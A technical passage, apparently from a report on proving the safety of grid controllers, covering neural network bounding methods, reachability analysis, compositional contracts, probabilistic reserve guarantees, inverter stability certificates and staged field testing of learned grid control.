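If b is 0, the second line forces y to be zero, and if b is 1, the third line forces y to equal z. These constraints reproduce the unit exactly, and a mixed-integer linear programming solver can find the input that gives the largest output.

Take a battery controller with two units. Its input x is how far frequency is below 50 Hz, from 0 to 1 Hz, and its output in gigawatts is

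4 × ReLU(x − 0.2) − 4 × ReLU(x − 0.7)

The controller does nothing for the first 0.2 Hz, then adds 4 GW per hertz until it reaches 2 GW at 0.7 Hz. Beyond that point, the second unit cancels any further rise. Suppose the batteries can supply 2.5 GW and an assessor wants proof that the controller never commands more.

The crudest method bounds each unit separately. The first unit's output is at most 0.8 and the second's is at least 0, so the command is at most 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 GW. The proof fails because the method combines values that never occur together. When the first unit's output is 0.8, the second's is 0.3, not 0.

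CROWN, a widely used bounding method, encloses each ReLU between two straight lines in x and adds up the lines. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, which for the first unit gives 0.8x. The lower line passes through the kink with any slope from 0 to 1. CROWN picks this slope by a quick rule. Here the rule gives a slope of 0 for the second unit, so the bound is 3.2 GW, the same as before. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for a better slope. With a slope of 0.8, the second unit is at least 0.8(x − 0.7), so the command is at most 3.2x − 3.2(x − 0.7), or 2.24 GW for every x, which is enough for the proof.

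Another refinement, β-CROWN, also splits the problem into cases. If x is below 0.7, the second unit is off and the command is at most 2 GW. If x is above 0.7, both units are on and the command is exactly 2 GW.

| Method | Lowest command (GW) | Highest command (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit separately | −1.2 | 3.2 |
| CROWN | −0.8 | 3.2 |
| α-CROWN | −0.24 | 2.24 |
| β-CROWN or mixed-integer program | 0 | 2 |

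CROWN needs a single pass through the network. The exact methods can answer any such question given enough time, but a network with 750 units has up to 2⁷⁵⁰ on/off combinations of those units. Solvers rule out most combinations in bulk, but sometimes too many remain to check. When a fast method fails, it returns "unknown", which is not evidence that the controller is unsafe.

### Dispatch networks on grids of up to 793 nodes

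Giraud and colleagues applied these methods to AC optimal power flow, the problem of finding the cheapest generator settings that respect every limit on generators, voltages and lines. Conventional solvers are slow at this, but neural networks can approximate their answers quickly. The team's fastest networks were 6,780 to 60,397 times faster than the solver.

Ordinary training penalises violations only in the examples it uses. The team added a penalty on the CROWN bound, so that training also lowers the worst possible violation for any demand in the permitted range. Training recalculates this bound constantly, so they used basic CROWN there and saved the slower refinements for the final guarantee. The final checker can only test whether violations stay below a given threshold, so the team used a binary search to find the lowest threshold it could prove before time ran out.

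The test grids had 57, 118, 300 and 793 nodes, and demand at each node could lie anywhere between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. The table gives results for neural networks that predict the voltage at every node, from which all other quantities can be calculated algebraically. Values are in per unit, meaning multiples of a base value, which for power is normally 100 MW. The arrows run from the results of ordinary training to those of training with the extra penalty.

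| Nodes | Proved limit on generator power violation | Proved limit on voltage violation | Largest generator power violation in 5,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 68.9 → 0.73 | 3.44 → 0.13 | 0.10 → 0.30 |
| 118 | 71.0 → 2.32 | 1.32 → 0.38 | 1.21 → 1.48 |
| 300 | 171.9 → 17.2 | 2.73 → 0.37 | 3.80 → 3.70 |
| 793 | 3,820 → 4.66 | 53.0 → 0.35 | 0.75 → 0.76 |

The proved limits fell by factors of about 3 to 800, but the last column hardly improved and got worse in some rows. A value of 3,820 would mean exceeding a generator's limit by 382 GW on a grid with a total demand of 13 GW, so it mostly reflects how loose the bound was. Much of the gain therefore came from making the networks easier to bound. This is still useful to an assessor, who can rely only on proved limits.

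The remaining limits are too high for service. Grids normally keep voltage within about 5% of nominal, and a violation of 0.35 per unit puts it a further 35% of nominal outside that band. The 57-node grid is the only one on which the team proved that the neural network never overloads a line. Giraud and colleagues point out that software can clamp a generator setting that is too high, but it can't directly clamp voltages and line flows because they follow from physics.

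The extra computing lengthened the voltage network's training modestly, from 20 to 28 hours for the 793-node grid and from 1.4 to 1.6 hours for the 57-node grid. The search for a proved limit ran for up to 100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the two larger ones. More time would probably have tightened some of the results.

### Why a safe setpoint is not a stable closed loop

The equations of optimal power flow describe a grid in steady state, so a neural network that satisfies all of them can still cause trouble as the grid moves from one setpoint to the next. Suppose a new setpoint on the example grid moves 1.8 GW of output from one group of power stations to another. If the first group cuts its output at once and the second takes ten seconds to replace it, frequency falls to 48.5 Hz, as in the earlier example of a ten-second response, even though both setpoints could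 pass every check. Giraud and colleagues leave to future work the limits on how fast generators can change output.

The study also accepts setpoints with a mismatch of up to 1% between total generation and demand. On the example grid, 1% is 300 MW, and a shortfall of that size would lower frequency by 0.05 Hz per second until primary response covered it.

A guarantee about frequency has to include the grid's equations as well as the network, because each of the controller's commands changes the next measurement. The two-unit controller's output never exceeds 2 GW, however late its commands arrive, but a three-second delay would keep frequency on the example grid swinging indefinitely after a 1.8 GW loss.

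### Reachable sets

Reachability analysis starts from a set of possible grid states and considers every permitted disturbance. The states the grid could then occupy at a given time are called the reachable set. Calculating this set exactly is usually impossible, so the software calculates a larger one that certainly contains it. If the larger set includes no forbidden states, the grid model can't enter one; otherwise the result is "unknown".

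For the simplest model, the calculation takes a few lines. Suppose frequency on the example grid starts anywhere between 49.85 and 50.15 Hz, the lost supply varies from moment to moment between 0 and 1.8 GW, and droop and the fall in demand together contribute 4.2 GW per hertz. Because the model has a single variable, every possible path stays between the one with the lowest start and the full loss and the one with the highest start and no loss. Frequency is therefore between 49.71 and 50.07 Hz after one second, and it never falls below 49.57 Hz.

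With more variables, the software has to follow a shape through many dimensions. Albustami and colleagues describe a typical procedure:

1. Replace the grid's equations with a linear approximation at the centre of the current set.
2. Move the whole set forward by one short time step.
3. Enlarge it by a bound on the error of the approximation, and repeat.

Their sets are zonotopes, many-sided shapes that are easy to move and stretch. Simple boxes overestimate the set when a grid oscillates, because oscillation rotates it. The upright box around a square turned by 45° is 41% wider than the square. If each new box is drawn around the previous one, the box is 16 times as wide after eight such turns, although the true set has not grown.

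Albustami and colleagues trace the method's use on full grid equations to Matthias Althoff. He and Bruce Krogh developed an algorithm for models that combine the motion of machines with the power flows between them, and applied it to a 14-node grid. In 2014, Althoff verified a 30-node grid without simplifying the model, covering stability after a fault, variable renewable output and voltage limits. *Beyond Binary Controllability* (2026) reviews later doctoral work that used reachable sets to estimate which states a grid can recover from and to help design controllers.

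### Results on 39 nodes

The largest dynamic models that researchers verified this way in 2025 and 2026 appear to have 39 nodes. Albustami and colleagues kept the detailed equations, with ten generators and more than 170 network variables. They proved that frequency deviates by at most 0.1 Hz, within a band of ±0.5 Hz, while load rises by 2% with a forecast error of ±1%. The calculation took about eight minutes and covers 2.5 seconds of operation. The specification covers 60 seconds, and frequency on the example grid could still be falling after 2.5 seconds.

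The paper's purpose was to verify a grid with a safety filter attached, but the filter probably did not act in this case. In the team's simulation of a harsher event on the same grid, a generator trip, the ordinary governors were sufficient and the filter never acted. In a preliminary attempt at a 140-node grid, even the preparatory algebra did not finish in a practical time.

The team also had trouble choosing a disturbance set. They first bounded how sharply load could change, but on a smaller grid those bounds allowed load to swing by 4,000 times its normal value within 1.5 seconds, and no controller could pass such a test. They replaced the bounds with a narrow band around a forecast, so the guarantee now depends on the forecast.

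*Reachability Analysis for Power Systems with Heterogeneous Resources via Jordan Transformation* (Ajeyemi, Colot and colleagues, 2026) reduces a 39-node grid with five conventional generators and five inverter-based plants to a linear model, giving up detail for speed. It encloses the model's oscillating parts in circles, which do not grow when rotated. Bounding six seconds of operation took about 0.1 seconds, whereas 30 detailed simulations took 384 seconds. A control room could repeat a calculation that fast whenever conditions changed.

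The detailed simulations mostly stayed within the calculated limits, but at one inverter the frequency went outside them for about a tenth of a second. This happened because the linear model, for which the limits are correct, leaves out the fast electronics that measure frequency there. An assessor would have to add a margin for such errors, and 30 simulations are not enough to prove how large it must be.

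*Safe Control of Semi-Explicit Differential-Algebraic Systems* (2026) takes a more algebraic approach, sum-of-squares verification, which proves that an expression is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. The paper tests the method on a grid with two nodes, whereas detailed models of the British grid have a thousand or more. Even in this small test, a safety filter designed without the network equations let the grid leave the safe region, while one that included them did not.

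### Proving each area separately

One way to reach that size is to divide the grid into areas and prove something about each. This also helps with maintenance. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems* (2020) notes that when a proof covers the whole system, even a tiny change to one component means starting again. The areas are linked by contracts, which *Contract Composition for Dynamical Control Systems* (2022) defines as pairs of assumptions and guarantees. An area's controllers guarantee certain behaviour as long as its neighbours stay within certain limits.

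Suppose a direct-current cable joins the example grid to a neighbour and sends 1 GW towards the side with the lower frequency for each hertz of difference. The example grid can lose 1.8 GW and responds with 4.2 GW per hertz. The neighbour can lose 1 GW and responds with 4 GW per hertz. Each contract assumes that the other grid stays within 0.5 Hz of nominal. If responses are instant, the largest possible falls are

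- example grid: (1.8 + 0.5) / (4.2 + 1) = 0.44 Hz
- neighbour: (1 + 0.5) / (4 + 1) = 0.30 Hz

Both are smaller than the assumed 0.5 Hz, so the contracts are compatible. Although each guarantee relies on the other, the argument isn't circular, because frequency can't jump. The first grid to reach 0.5 Hz would have to do so while the other was still within 0.5 Hz, and the calculation rules that out.

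A joint calculation gives falls of 0.40 and 0.28 Hz, so the contracts are slightly pessimistic. But they let the neighbour's operator replace its controllers by showing only that its own guarantee still holds. Areas joined by ordinary alternating-current lines are harder to separate because they share one frequency in the long run, so their contracts must also limit the power and the voltage angle between them.

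*Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026), which ARIA funded, gives a general theory. In it, a component's guarantee depends on its present state and not on its present input, which removes the circularity. If every component is in a safe state now, every guarantee holds, so the neighbours' assumptions also hold and every component's next state is safe.

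They extend the idea to stability with one Lyapunov function for each component. Say two areas have functions V₁ and V₂ such that

dV₁/dt ≤ −V₁ + 0.3V₂ and dV₂/dt ≤ −V₂ + 0.5V₁

Each function would fall by itself, but the other area pushes it up. Their sum changes at a rate of at most −0.5V₁ − 0.7V₂, so the whole system settles. Capucci and Myers use the term slack for the part of each area's decay that offsets its effect on the other area. The proof works only if some decay is left over, and it would fail if both 0.3 and 0.5 were 1.2. The paper contains no grid calculation and leaves practical software to later work, so engineers would still have to find a suitable function for every area.

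### When samples replace bounds

In *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis*, Han, Xu and Zhang (2025) also build a large result from small parts, but they do not prove that the parts fit together. They train nine small neural networks, one for each kind of node, line or pair of nodes, and add the outputs to get an energy function for the whole grid. The same nine networks can be used for a grid of any layout.

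For small grids (initially 6 to 15 nodes), a solver checks the energy function over the entire range of states, within a small tolerance. This is too slow for larger grids, so the team tests samples instead, 100 million for each layout with 200 nodes or more. Han and colleagues argue that a function proved on many small grids and tested on many larger ones is almost certain to be valid on the larger ones. The grids' shared structure makes this plausible, but it does not rule out an error that appears only when hundreds of parts interact.

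One method for microgrids trains a condition that each node can check locally and that should imply stability of the whole grid. The method checks this condition only by sampling. For a 123-node microgrid, the condition first passed a check on 20,000 samples after fewer than 300 rounds of training. A larger check on 40,000 samples then found unstable cases that the condition had wrongly accepted, and it did not pass both checks until round 412.

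The final version also worked on microgrids with 4 and 33 nodes. But when the team removed one node from the 123-node microgrid, which is an ordinary event on a grid, the condition stayed valid for only 40 of the 42 resulting layouts. Conditions trained on smaller microgrids did far worse when applied to larger ones. Only 7% of the cases that the 4-node condition accepted as stable on the 123-node microgrid were actually stable.

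Even 100 million samples cover very little of a large grid's range. A grid with 200 nodes has at least 200 variables, and a high and a low value for only 27 of them give 134 million combinations. Random sampling can estimate how often failures occur if the samples reflect the conditions the grid will meet, but it may miss a worst case that lies in a very small region. A bound on the worst case covers every combination in one calculation.

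Test samples complement a proven upper bound by giving a lower bound on the worst case. For the 793-node dispatch network that Giraud and colleagues trained with the extra penalty, the worst generator power violation lies between the 0.76 found in tests and the proven upper bound of 4.66. A single bad sample can also be enough to reject a network without any proof, as with their 300-node network, which exceeded generator limits by up to 370 MW in tests.

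## Guarantees when wind, solar output and inertia vary

A worst-case bound covers every disturbance in its set, but the calculation usually treats the grid itself as fixed. Wind and solar power complicate this in three ways. Their output fluctuates, which changes the imbalance the controller has to correct. They also shift the operating point, the pattern of flows and voltages around which engineers simplify their models. For example, a line carrying 87% of its theoretical maximum resists a further change in the voltage angle between its ends only half as strongly as a lightly loaded line. Finally, the grid's dynamics change when inverter-based resources replace synchronous machines.

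### The example grid on a windy night

Suppose synchronous machines supply only 12 of the example grid's 30 GW on a windy night, and inertia drops from 150 to 60 GVA·s. The same 1.8 GW loss now lowers frequency at 50 × 1.8 / (2 × 60) = 0.75 Hz per second. Without a response, frequency falls to 48.8 Hz in 1.6 seconds instead of 4.

The limit on the controller's gain falls too. With the two short lags from the earlier stability calculation, M drops from 10 to 4 seconds and the equation becomes

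0.4s³ + 2.9s² + 4.7s + (1 + K) = 0

The Routh test requires 2.9 × 4.7 to exceed 0.4 × (1 + K), so K must be less than about 33, compared with about 75 at normal inertia. A controller with a gain of 50, or 30 GW per hertz, passes at noon in winter, when each swing of frequency is about 60% as large as the one before. With the same controller, each swing on the windy night is about 1.6 times as large as the last. Lower demand at night makes little difference, since a demand of 20 GW would reduce the limit in gigawatts per hertz by only about 5%.

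| Inertia (GVA·s) | Fall after a 1.8 GW loss (Hz per second) | Latest time for a steadily rising response to reach full power and hold 49.2 Hz (seconds) | Highest stable gain K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.30 | 5.3 | 75 |
| 102 | 0.44 | 3.6 | 53 |
| 60 | 0.75 | 2.1 | 33 |
| 30 | 1.50 | 1.1 | 19 |

### Robust guarantees

A robust guarantee holds for every disturbance in a bounded set and uses no probabilities. The barrier certificate described earlier is one, and a more general theorem shows what happens when a controller falls slightly short of the barrier condition. With h again as the distance of frequency above its limit, suppose that for every disturbance in the set

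dh/dt ≥ −a × h − δ

where δ is the largest shortfall. If h starts at or above −δ/a, it stays there, so frequency can never go more than δ/a below the limit. Albustami and colleagues prove a version for their more detailed model, on the assumption that the grid stays within the region where the model is valid.

Suppose a = 1 per second, the frequency limit is 49.2 Hz, and the grid loses 2.1 GW when the designer planned for 1.8 GW. With 150 GVA·s of inertia, the extra 0.3 GW adds 0.05 Hz per second to the rate of fall, so frequency stays above 49.15 Hz. With 60 GVA·s, frequency can fall to 49.08 Hz after the same loss.

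The drawback of a robust guarantee is that the controller must always act as it would in the worst case. To satisfy the barrier condition at 60 GVA·s, it must supply at least 1.8 − 2.4 × (f − 49.2) GW after the loss. This rule also satisfies the condition at every higher inertia. But a droop controller responds the same way to a power station trip and an ordinary dip, so it would deliver 0.36 GW whenever frequency fell to 49.8 Hz, which is within Britain's standard range. At 150 GVA·s, no response would be needed until frequency fell to 49.5 Hz.

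Robust certificates are also all or nothing. When Albustami and colleagues simulated a 20% rise in load over two seconds, their 39-node grid collapsed after 2.6 seconds without the safety filter. With the filter, the grid survived, but voltage still left its permitted band, so no certificate was possible.

### Probabilistic guarantees

A chance constraint accepts a small, stated probability of failure. Costilla-Enriquez, Weng and Ortega-Vazquez (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration of Day-Ahead Flexibility Reserve Requirements Under Distribution Shift*, write the constraint for reserves as

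P(−R_down ≤ e ≤ R_up) ≥ 1 − α

Here e is the error in the forecast of net load (demand minus wind and solar output), R_down and R_up are the downward and upward reserves held, and α is the accepted miss rate.

The probabilistic constraint requires less reserve than a worst-case constraint, but using it requires knowing how likely large errors are. If errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 GW, 0.8 GW of upward reserve is enough 95% of the time, and 2.4 GW is enough in all but one hour in a million. The 2.4 GW figure depends entirely on the far tail of the distribution, where there are hardly any records to confirm it.

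A chance constraint applies to one moment, whereas a stochastic barrier certificate covers a whole path. Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2025), in *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, restate the standard theorem. It needs a function B of the grid's state such that

- B ≥ 0 everywhere,
- B ≤ γ in every possible starting state,
- B ≥ 1 in every unsafe state, and
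- from any state that is not unsafe, the expected value of B after the next step is no higher than its present value.

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most γ. By the same reasoning, a gambler who starts with 10 pence, plays only fair games and can't go into debt has at most a 10% chance of ever holding £1.

The theorem assumes that the random disturbance at each step has a known distribution and doesn't depend on earlier disturbances. Wind forecast errors can persist for hours, so the model needs extra variables to represent that persistence.

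The bound can also be extremely loose. Oumer and colleagues give an example with one variable, which halves at every step and receives a little noise. It starts between 2 and 2.3, and the unsafe states lie between 1.6 and 1.9. The first step takes it past them to about 1.0 to 1.15, and only noise of at least nine standard deviations would make it land in them. The true probability of safety is practically 100%, but the method proves a lower bound of only 0.6% with a polynomial B of degree three, and 39% with degree ten. Oumer and colleagues tighten such bounds by combining several simpler functions. A grid operator would need a very tight bound, because the British tolerance for a fall to 48.8 Hz is about 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

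### Distribution-free guarantees

Scenario and conformal methods don't require knowing the error distribution. The simplest scenario method sets the reserve equal to the largest of N recorded errors. If past and future errors are independent draws from one distribution, the probability that more than a fraction q of future errors will exceed this reserve is at most (1 − q)^N. For q = 1%, 1,375 records reduce this probability to at most one in a million. Tuning more quantities at once requires more records, and the standard theorem covers only convex optimisation problems, so it doesn't apply to training a typical neural network.

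Conformal prediction corrects a forecaster's uncertainty band. It scores each past forecast by how far the outcome fell outside the band, with a negative score if it fell inside. It sorts n past scores from smallest to largest and widens the next band by the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The new band contains the next outcome with probability at least 1 − α if the past and next scores are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. For 90% coverage and 1,000 scores, the method uses the 901st smallest. A one-in-a-million miss rate would require 999,999 scores, or 57 years of half-hourly data.

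Weather isn't exchangeable, and Somers (2026), in *The Cost of Coverage*, measured the consequences at two British wind farms, using six forecasting methods with a 90% coverage target. For day-ahead forecasts, two methods needed bands roughly 10 to 25% wider to reach the target. All six then averaged close to 90%, but several covered too much in light winds and too little in strong ones. Calibrating separately for light, medium and strong forecast winds brought coverage in forecast strong winds to between 87 and 92%, with slightly narrower bands overall.

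The separate calibration fails when the weather forecast is wrong. In 16% of the periods with strong winds, the forecast had predicted medium winds, and coverage in those periods was only about 55%. Most of these misses were power surpluses, which a controller also has to handle.

Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues avoid the assumption of exchangeability by correcting the band as results arrive:

new setting = old setting + step × (target miss rate − observed miss rate)

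Each correction changes the miss rate used to size the band, so a day with too many misses makes later bands wider. Adding up these corrections gives a bound on the average miss rate that holds for any sequence of errors. With a step of 0.05 and daily corrections, the average over two years can differ from the target by at most about 3 percentage points.

The team tested the method on 2024 and 2025 data from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator. Coverage was about 90%, with misses near 5% in each direction. A variant that limits the average size of the uncovered error used 5.3% less reserve than the uncorrected requirements. But 90% coverage leaves 876 hours a year uncovered, and the guarantee would allow many of them to fall in the same stormy month. The method helps size reserves for forecast errors, but it doesn't cover a sudden 1.8 GW loss, for which operators hold a separate reserve.

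### Grid-following and grid-forming inverters

These guarantees are of little use if the grid model misrepresents the inverters. A grid-following inverter uses a phase-locked loop to track the phase of the grid's voltage and injects current synchronized to that voltage, so it relies on other equipment to hold the voltage steady. A grid-forming inverter sets its own voltage and frequency, and lowers its frequency as its power output rises.

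Steep droop affects grid-following and grid-forming inverters differently. In the two-lag example, which resembles a grid-following battery, a steep response causes oscillations because the power arrives late. A grid-forming inverter measures power and sets frequency, so its droop setting is the inverse of K. *Decentralized Stability Certificates for Interoperability in Power-Electronics-Dominated Power Systems* (Huang, Häberle and colleagues, 2026) derives upper limits on this setting, which amount to a minimum K. With 2% droop, 30 GW of grid-forming inverters would add 30 GW per hertz, a gain of 50. The two-lag model rules out that gain on the windy night, but it doesn't describe these inverters.

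A stability guarantee also depends on how the power lines are modeled. Huang and colleagues derived stability conditions from three line models, and the conditions from the simplest put no limits on the droop settings. In their simulation of three grid-forming inverters on a nine-node grid, the grid was stable when all three inverters met the conditions from the most detailed line model, but became unstable when one met only the conditions from a simplified model. They also found that adding virtual inertia, which software imitates, doesn't always improve stability, so an assessor can't simply add it to the rotors' 60 GVA·s.

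Inverter manufacturers usually keep their control code secret. They typically supply a black-box simulation model, which engineers can run but not read (Gorbunov, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Systematic SDP Search for Decentralized Stability Certificates*). Engineers can still apply a small voltage oscillation at one frequency after another and record the current. The ratio of current to voltage is the inverter's admittance, and many stability tests need only that. But this kind of scan describes the inverter only at the operating point and software version tested.

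### Stability tests for each plant

Engineers can use these scans to run a stability test on each plant separately, without assembling a model of every manufacturer's controls. The classical test is passivity, which requires a plant to absorb energy from oscillations at every frequency. Passive plants joined by ordinary lines form a stable grid in any layout.

Some rules already include this idea. Huang and colleagues report that NERC wants grid-forming inverters to be passive from 0 to 300 Hz, while the Finnish operator Fingrid requires positive resistance from 0 to 47 Hz and from 53 to 250 Hz. Fingrid probably exempts the range around 50 Hz to allow droop control, which slowly adjusts a 50 Hz voltage. According to Gorbunov and colleagues, practical droop-controlled inverters are not passive during such slow changes, whatever their droop settings, so a strict passivity requirement would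 rule out many good designs.

Gorbunov and colleagues therefore multiply the admittance of every plant and line by the same small matrix, then test whether each product is positive definite. They use software to find the best matrix for each frequency. An oscillation can sustain itself only if some pattern of voltages makes the currents through all the plants and lines cancel out. If every product is positive definite, so is their sum, and no such pattern exists. The result holds for any number of these plants in any layout. It assumes linear models and a continuous path, free of certain irregularities, from a grid already known to be stable to the one being tested.

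On a 39-node grid with ten grid-forming inverters, the method certified a range of droop settings that includes 2% for frequency combined with 1% for voltage. Simulations of three pairs of settings near the edge of the range covered 200 random placements of the inverters, out of more than 20 million, and all were stable. The certificate has a gap because the software tests the condition at a finite set of frequencies and only estimates the error between them, so an assessor should ask for a strict bound on that error.

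Huang and colleagues compare each plant with a description of the network that the operator supplies. On a nine-node grid with three grid-following inverters, two passed and the third failed for oscillations between 15 and 53 Hz. A simulation showed sustained oscillations. After the team slowed the third inverter's phase-locked loop from 96 to 20 radians per second, the inverter passed and the oscillations died out. Unlike the certificate from Gorbunov and colleagues, this one depends on the network's strength, so the operator has to repeat the comparison when the grid loses an important line or grid-forming plant.

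A plant that fails such a test may still be harmless. In *Decentralized Small Gain and Phase Stability Conditions for Grid-Forming Converters*, Cifelli and Anta (2025) found that a common pair of tests often cannot be used for grid-forming inverters at low frequencies. They extended the tests by describing the inverter and the network in different coordinates.

All these tests concern small disturbances near one operating point, so they certify stability but not compliance with the 49.2 Hz limit. Their certificates can remain valid if the operating point moves somewhat. In the method from Gorbunov and colleagues, the certificate remains valid for any change in a plant's admittance smaller than a margin that the software calculates.

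### How wide a certificate's range can be

A certificate should state its range in quantities that appear in the proof, such as inertia, the largest loss, communication delay and available battery power. Renewable share is useful to include, but it is a poor substitute for these quantities because the same share can occur at different levels of inertia. If synchronous plant stores 5 GVA·s per gigawatt of capacity, 12 GW of plant at full output provides the windy night's 60 GVA·s. Running 24 GW of plant at half output would provide 120 GVA·s with the same renewable share.

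A national inertia total can also hide a weak region. *Frequency Security Assessment in Power Systems With High Penetration of Renewables* (2026) therefore sets a separate minimum inertia for each important node, based on the imbalance divided by the permitted rate of change of frequency. *Critical Inertia of the Three U.S. Interconnections* (2026) notes that many methods for finding minimum inertia repeat simulations at one inertia level after another, which takes a lot of computing on a model of a large grid.

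Published proofs and tests often cover a narrow range of conditions. The stability condition that Kamal and colleagues use for their microgrid contains a single inertia constant. Mo and Liu tested their controller with inertia in one area cut by 20%, but on the windy night inertia falls by 60%. The range should also include which lines are in service because, as Han and colleagues point out, earlier neural Lyapunov functions become invalid after any change in the network's layout.

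A controller can be certified over a range of inertia by finding a single Lyapunov function V = xᵀPx that decreases at both ends of the range. For a linear model, the rate of change of V depends linearly on 1/M, so V also decreases at every inertia in between. The proof holds even if machines disconnect while frequency is still changing. In the two-lag example, such a function exists over the whole range from 60 to 150 GVA·s for a gain of 16, but not for a gain of 20. Gains up to 33 are stable at any fixed inertia in that range, so covering sudden changes in inertia this way roughly halves the permitted gain.

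The loss of performance is modest. With a gain of 16, frequency settles 0.18 Hz low after the 1.8 GW loss. A controller that only had to work at 150 GVA·s could use a gain of 37, half its stability limit, and settle 0.08 Hz low. The specification allows 0.5 Hz, so a controller can cover a wide range of inertia here and still meet it.

Response time is a harder limit. If batteries take one second to build up steadily to full power, and frequency starts at 50 Hz, the example grid can tolerate a further delay of 2.2 seconds with 150 GVA·s of inertia, 0.57 seconds with 60 and only 0.03 seconds with 30. With less than about 28 GVA·s, frequency falls below 49.2 Hz even with no further delay, whatever the gain.

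The designer could also certify several controllers, each for its own band of inertia. This would recover some performance, but switching repeatedly between two stable controllers can make a grid unstable, so the proof must also cover the switching. Or the operator could narrow the range of inertia by paying to keep more synchronous machines running. NESO's estimate of the savings from Britain's lower minimum inertia implies that this costs up to £5 million a year for each GVA·s. Giving up 0.1 Hz so that a controller works over a wider range seems a small loss compared with that expense.

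## Simulation, laboratory tests and field trials

Every certificate described so far holds for a model of the grid, and only tests can show how closely the model matches real equipment. Engineers usually test a new controller in stages, gradually replacing simulated parts with real ones. Later stages cost more but reveal mistakes that earlier ones can't.

### From a reduced model to real plant

The cheapest stage uses a reduced model such as the swing equation. A computer can simulate thousands of disturbances in minutes, but the model contains only the effects its author thought to include.

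Electromagnetic-transient simulation calculates voltage and current waveforms, often in steps of about 50 microseconds. It can represent the fast electronics inside inverters, which reduced models leave out. Simulating one minute of grid operation takes 1.2 million such steps, so engineers use this method for only a limited number of cases.

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the controller runs on its own processor while a simulator calculates the grid's response in real time. The simulator sends measurements to the controller and receives its commands, so the test covers the compiled program, its timing and its communication links. Sandia National Laboratories' *Ujjwol Tamrakar showcases energy storage control strategies at RT25 Conference* (2026) describes a platform of this kind for grid batteries. Engineers can also put real power equipment in the loop. Sandia Lab News reports that a team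 connected AI-driven voltage controls to commercial inverters. One researcher said simulations capture a grid's dynamics but can miss communication problems that appear when software exchanges data with real equipment.

The next step is shadow running, in which the new controller receives live measurements alongside the existing one, and engineers record its commands without carrying them out. This exposes the controller to noisy sensors, missing data and conditions that nobody thought to simulate, but it can't reveal faults that arise from feedback. On the windy night described earlier, a controller with a gain of 50 would make the example grid unstable. In shadow mode, the existing controller keeps frequency steady, and the log looks normal because the new one only commands 0.6 GW whenever frequency is 0.02 Hz low.

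A field trial on a small share of the generators and batteries closes the feedback loop only weakly. If the controller runs 1% of the batteries it was designed for, its gain is 0.5 instead of 50, and the other plant keeps the grid stable. Like prequalification, the trial tests whether the equipment follows commands, but instability caused by the controller's feedback would appear only after a much wider rollout. An isolated microgrid is a harder test of feedback because the new controller supplies most of the response.

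Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in Tennessee has facilities for several of these stages. Its researchers can start with large simulations, move to hardware at up to 13,800 volts and finish on a section of the laboratory's campus grid. The campus has real loads and sensors, but it draws power from the eastern North American grid, so its devices have almost no effect on the frequency they measure.

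*High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) lists accuracy and the ability to take manual control when a tool malfunctions among the requirements of control room staff. Shadow running gives evidence of accuracy, and a limited trial lets staff practise taking over.

### The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

The best-known public tests of learned grid control, the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions held between 2019 and 2023, took place entirely in simulation. The software agents acted every five minutes and mainly had to prevent line overloads by switching lines and rearranging connections at substations. They did not control frequency.

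The network in the 2019 challenge had 20 lines, 11 loads and 5 generators. According to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019), entrants had six weeks and could test their agents on unseen validation scenarios, but the organisers based the final ranking on 10 secret scenarios. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) explains that the winning team first trained a neural network to imitate an expert, then improved it by trial and error.

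The organisers made the 2020 competition much harder, with one track that had unplanned outages and another that had patterns of generation and demand the agents had not met in training. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) notes that the winning team, from the Chinese technology company Baidu, had no expertise in power systems. In both tracks, four of the top five entries combined machine learning with a simulator that checked possible actions before the agent chose one. The remaining entry used only fixed rules and simulation, according to *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024), so learning was useful but not essential for a high rank.

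Another lasting idea was to take no action unless a line is close to its limit. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) traces this rule to a 2019 entry and reports that all later L2RPN solutions used it. Researchers are still building on the competitions. In *MARL2GRID-TR*, Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026), three of whom work at the French grid operator RTE, present a benchmark in which several agents run a grid together.

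### HADREC and emergency control

HADREC, a project led by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, got closer to an operator's own data. From 2019 to 2022, the team trained neural networks to disconnect customers in an emergency, mainly to prevent voltage collapse. In an early announcement, PNNL (2019) said the method could reduce the number of affected customers by 20 to 65%.

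PNNL's final report, *High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control* (2023), describes tests on a synthetic Texas grid with 2,000 nodes and a model of a real grid with about 20,000. The team also built a hybrid that could switch between the learned controller and conventional rules, and tested it on the Texas grid with 110 starting conditions and 20 extreme faults. The project plan called for faults not used in training.

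The team used models and data from the utility PacifiCorp and reported a response about 20% faster than that of existing industrial software and a 70% improvement in the amount of generation that tripped. The results are promising, but they don't come from PacifiCorp's live controls. According to the milestone table, the method also met its performance targets, but the table doesn't give them.

An early paper from the project, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency LoadShedding of Power Systems* (2020), states that most learning methods can't ensure a system's safety, and tests a more cautious one on a 39-node grid. The HADREC team later released its code and connected the method to commercial grid-monitoring software. PNNL has since published work on frequency itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control of Wind Turbines for Fast Frequency Response* (2025) studies wind farms that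 run below full output to keep power in reserve for emergencies.

### A thousand devices that do not communicate

SAGEflex, the ARIA-funded Oxford project, studies much smaller devices. Its page, PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, lists two outputs from 2026. One is *GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026), which presents a training method for homes that each have a battery, a heat pump or a small generator.

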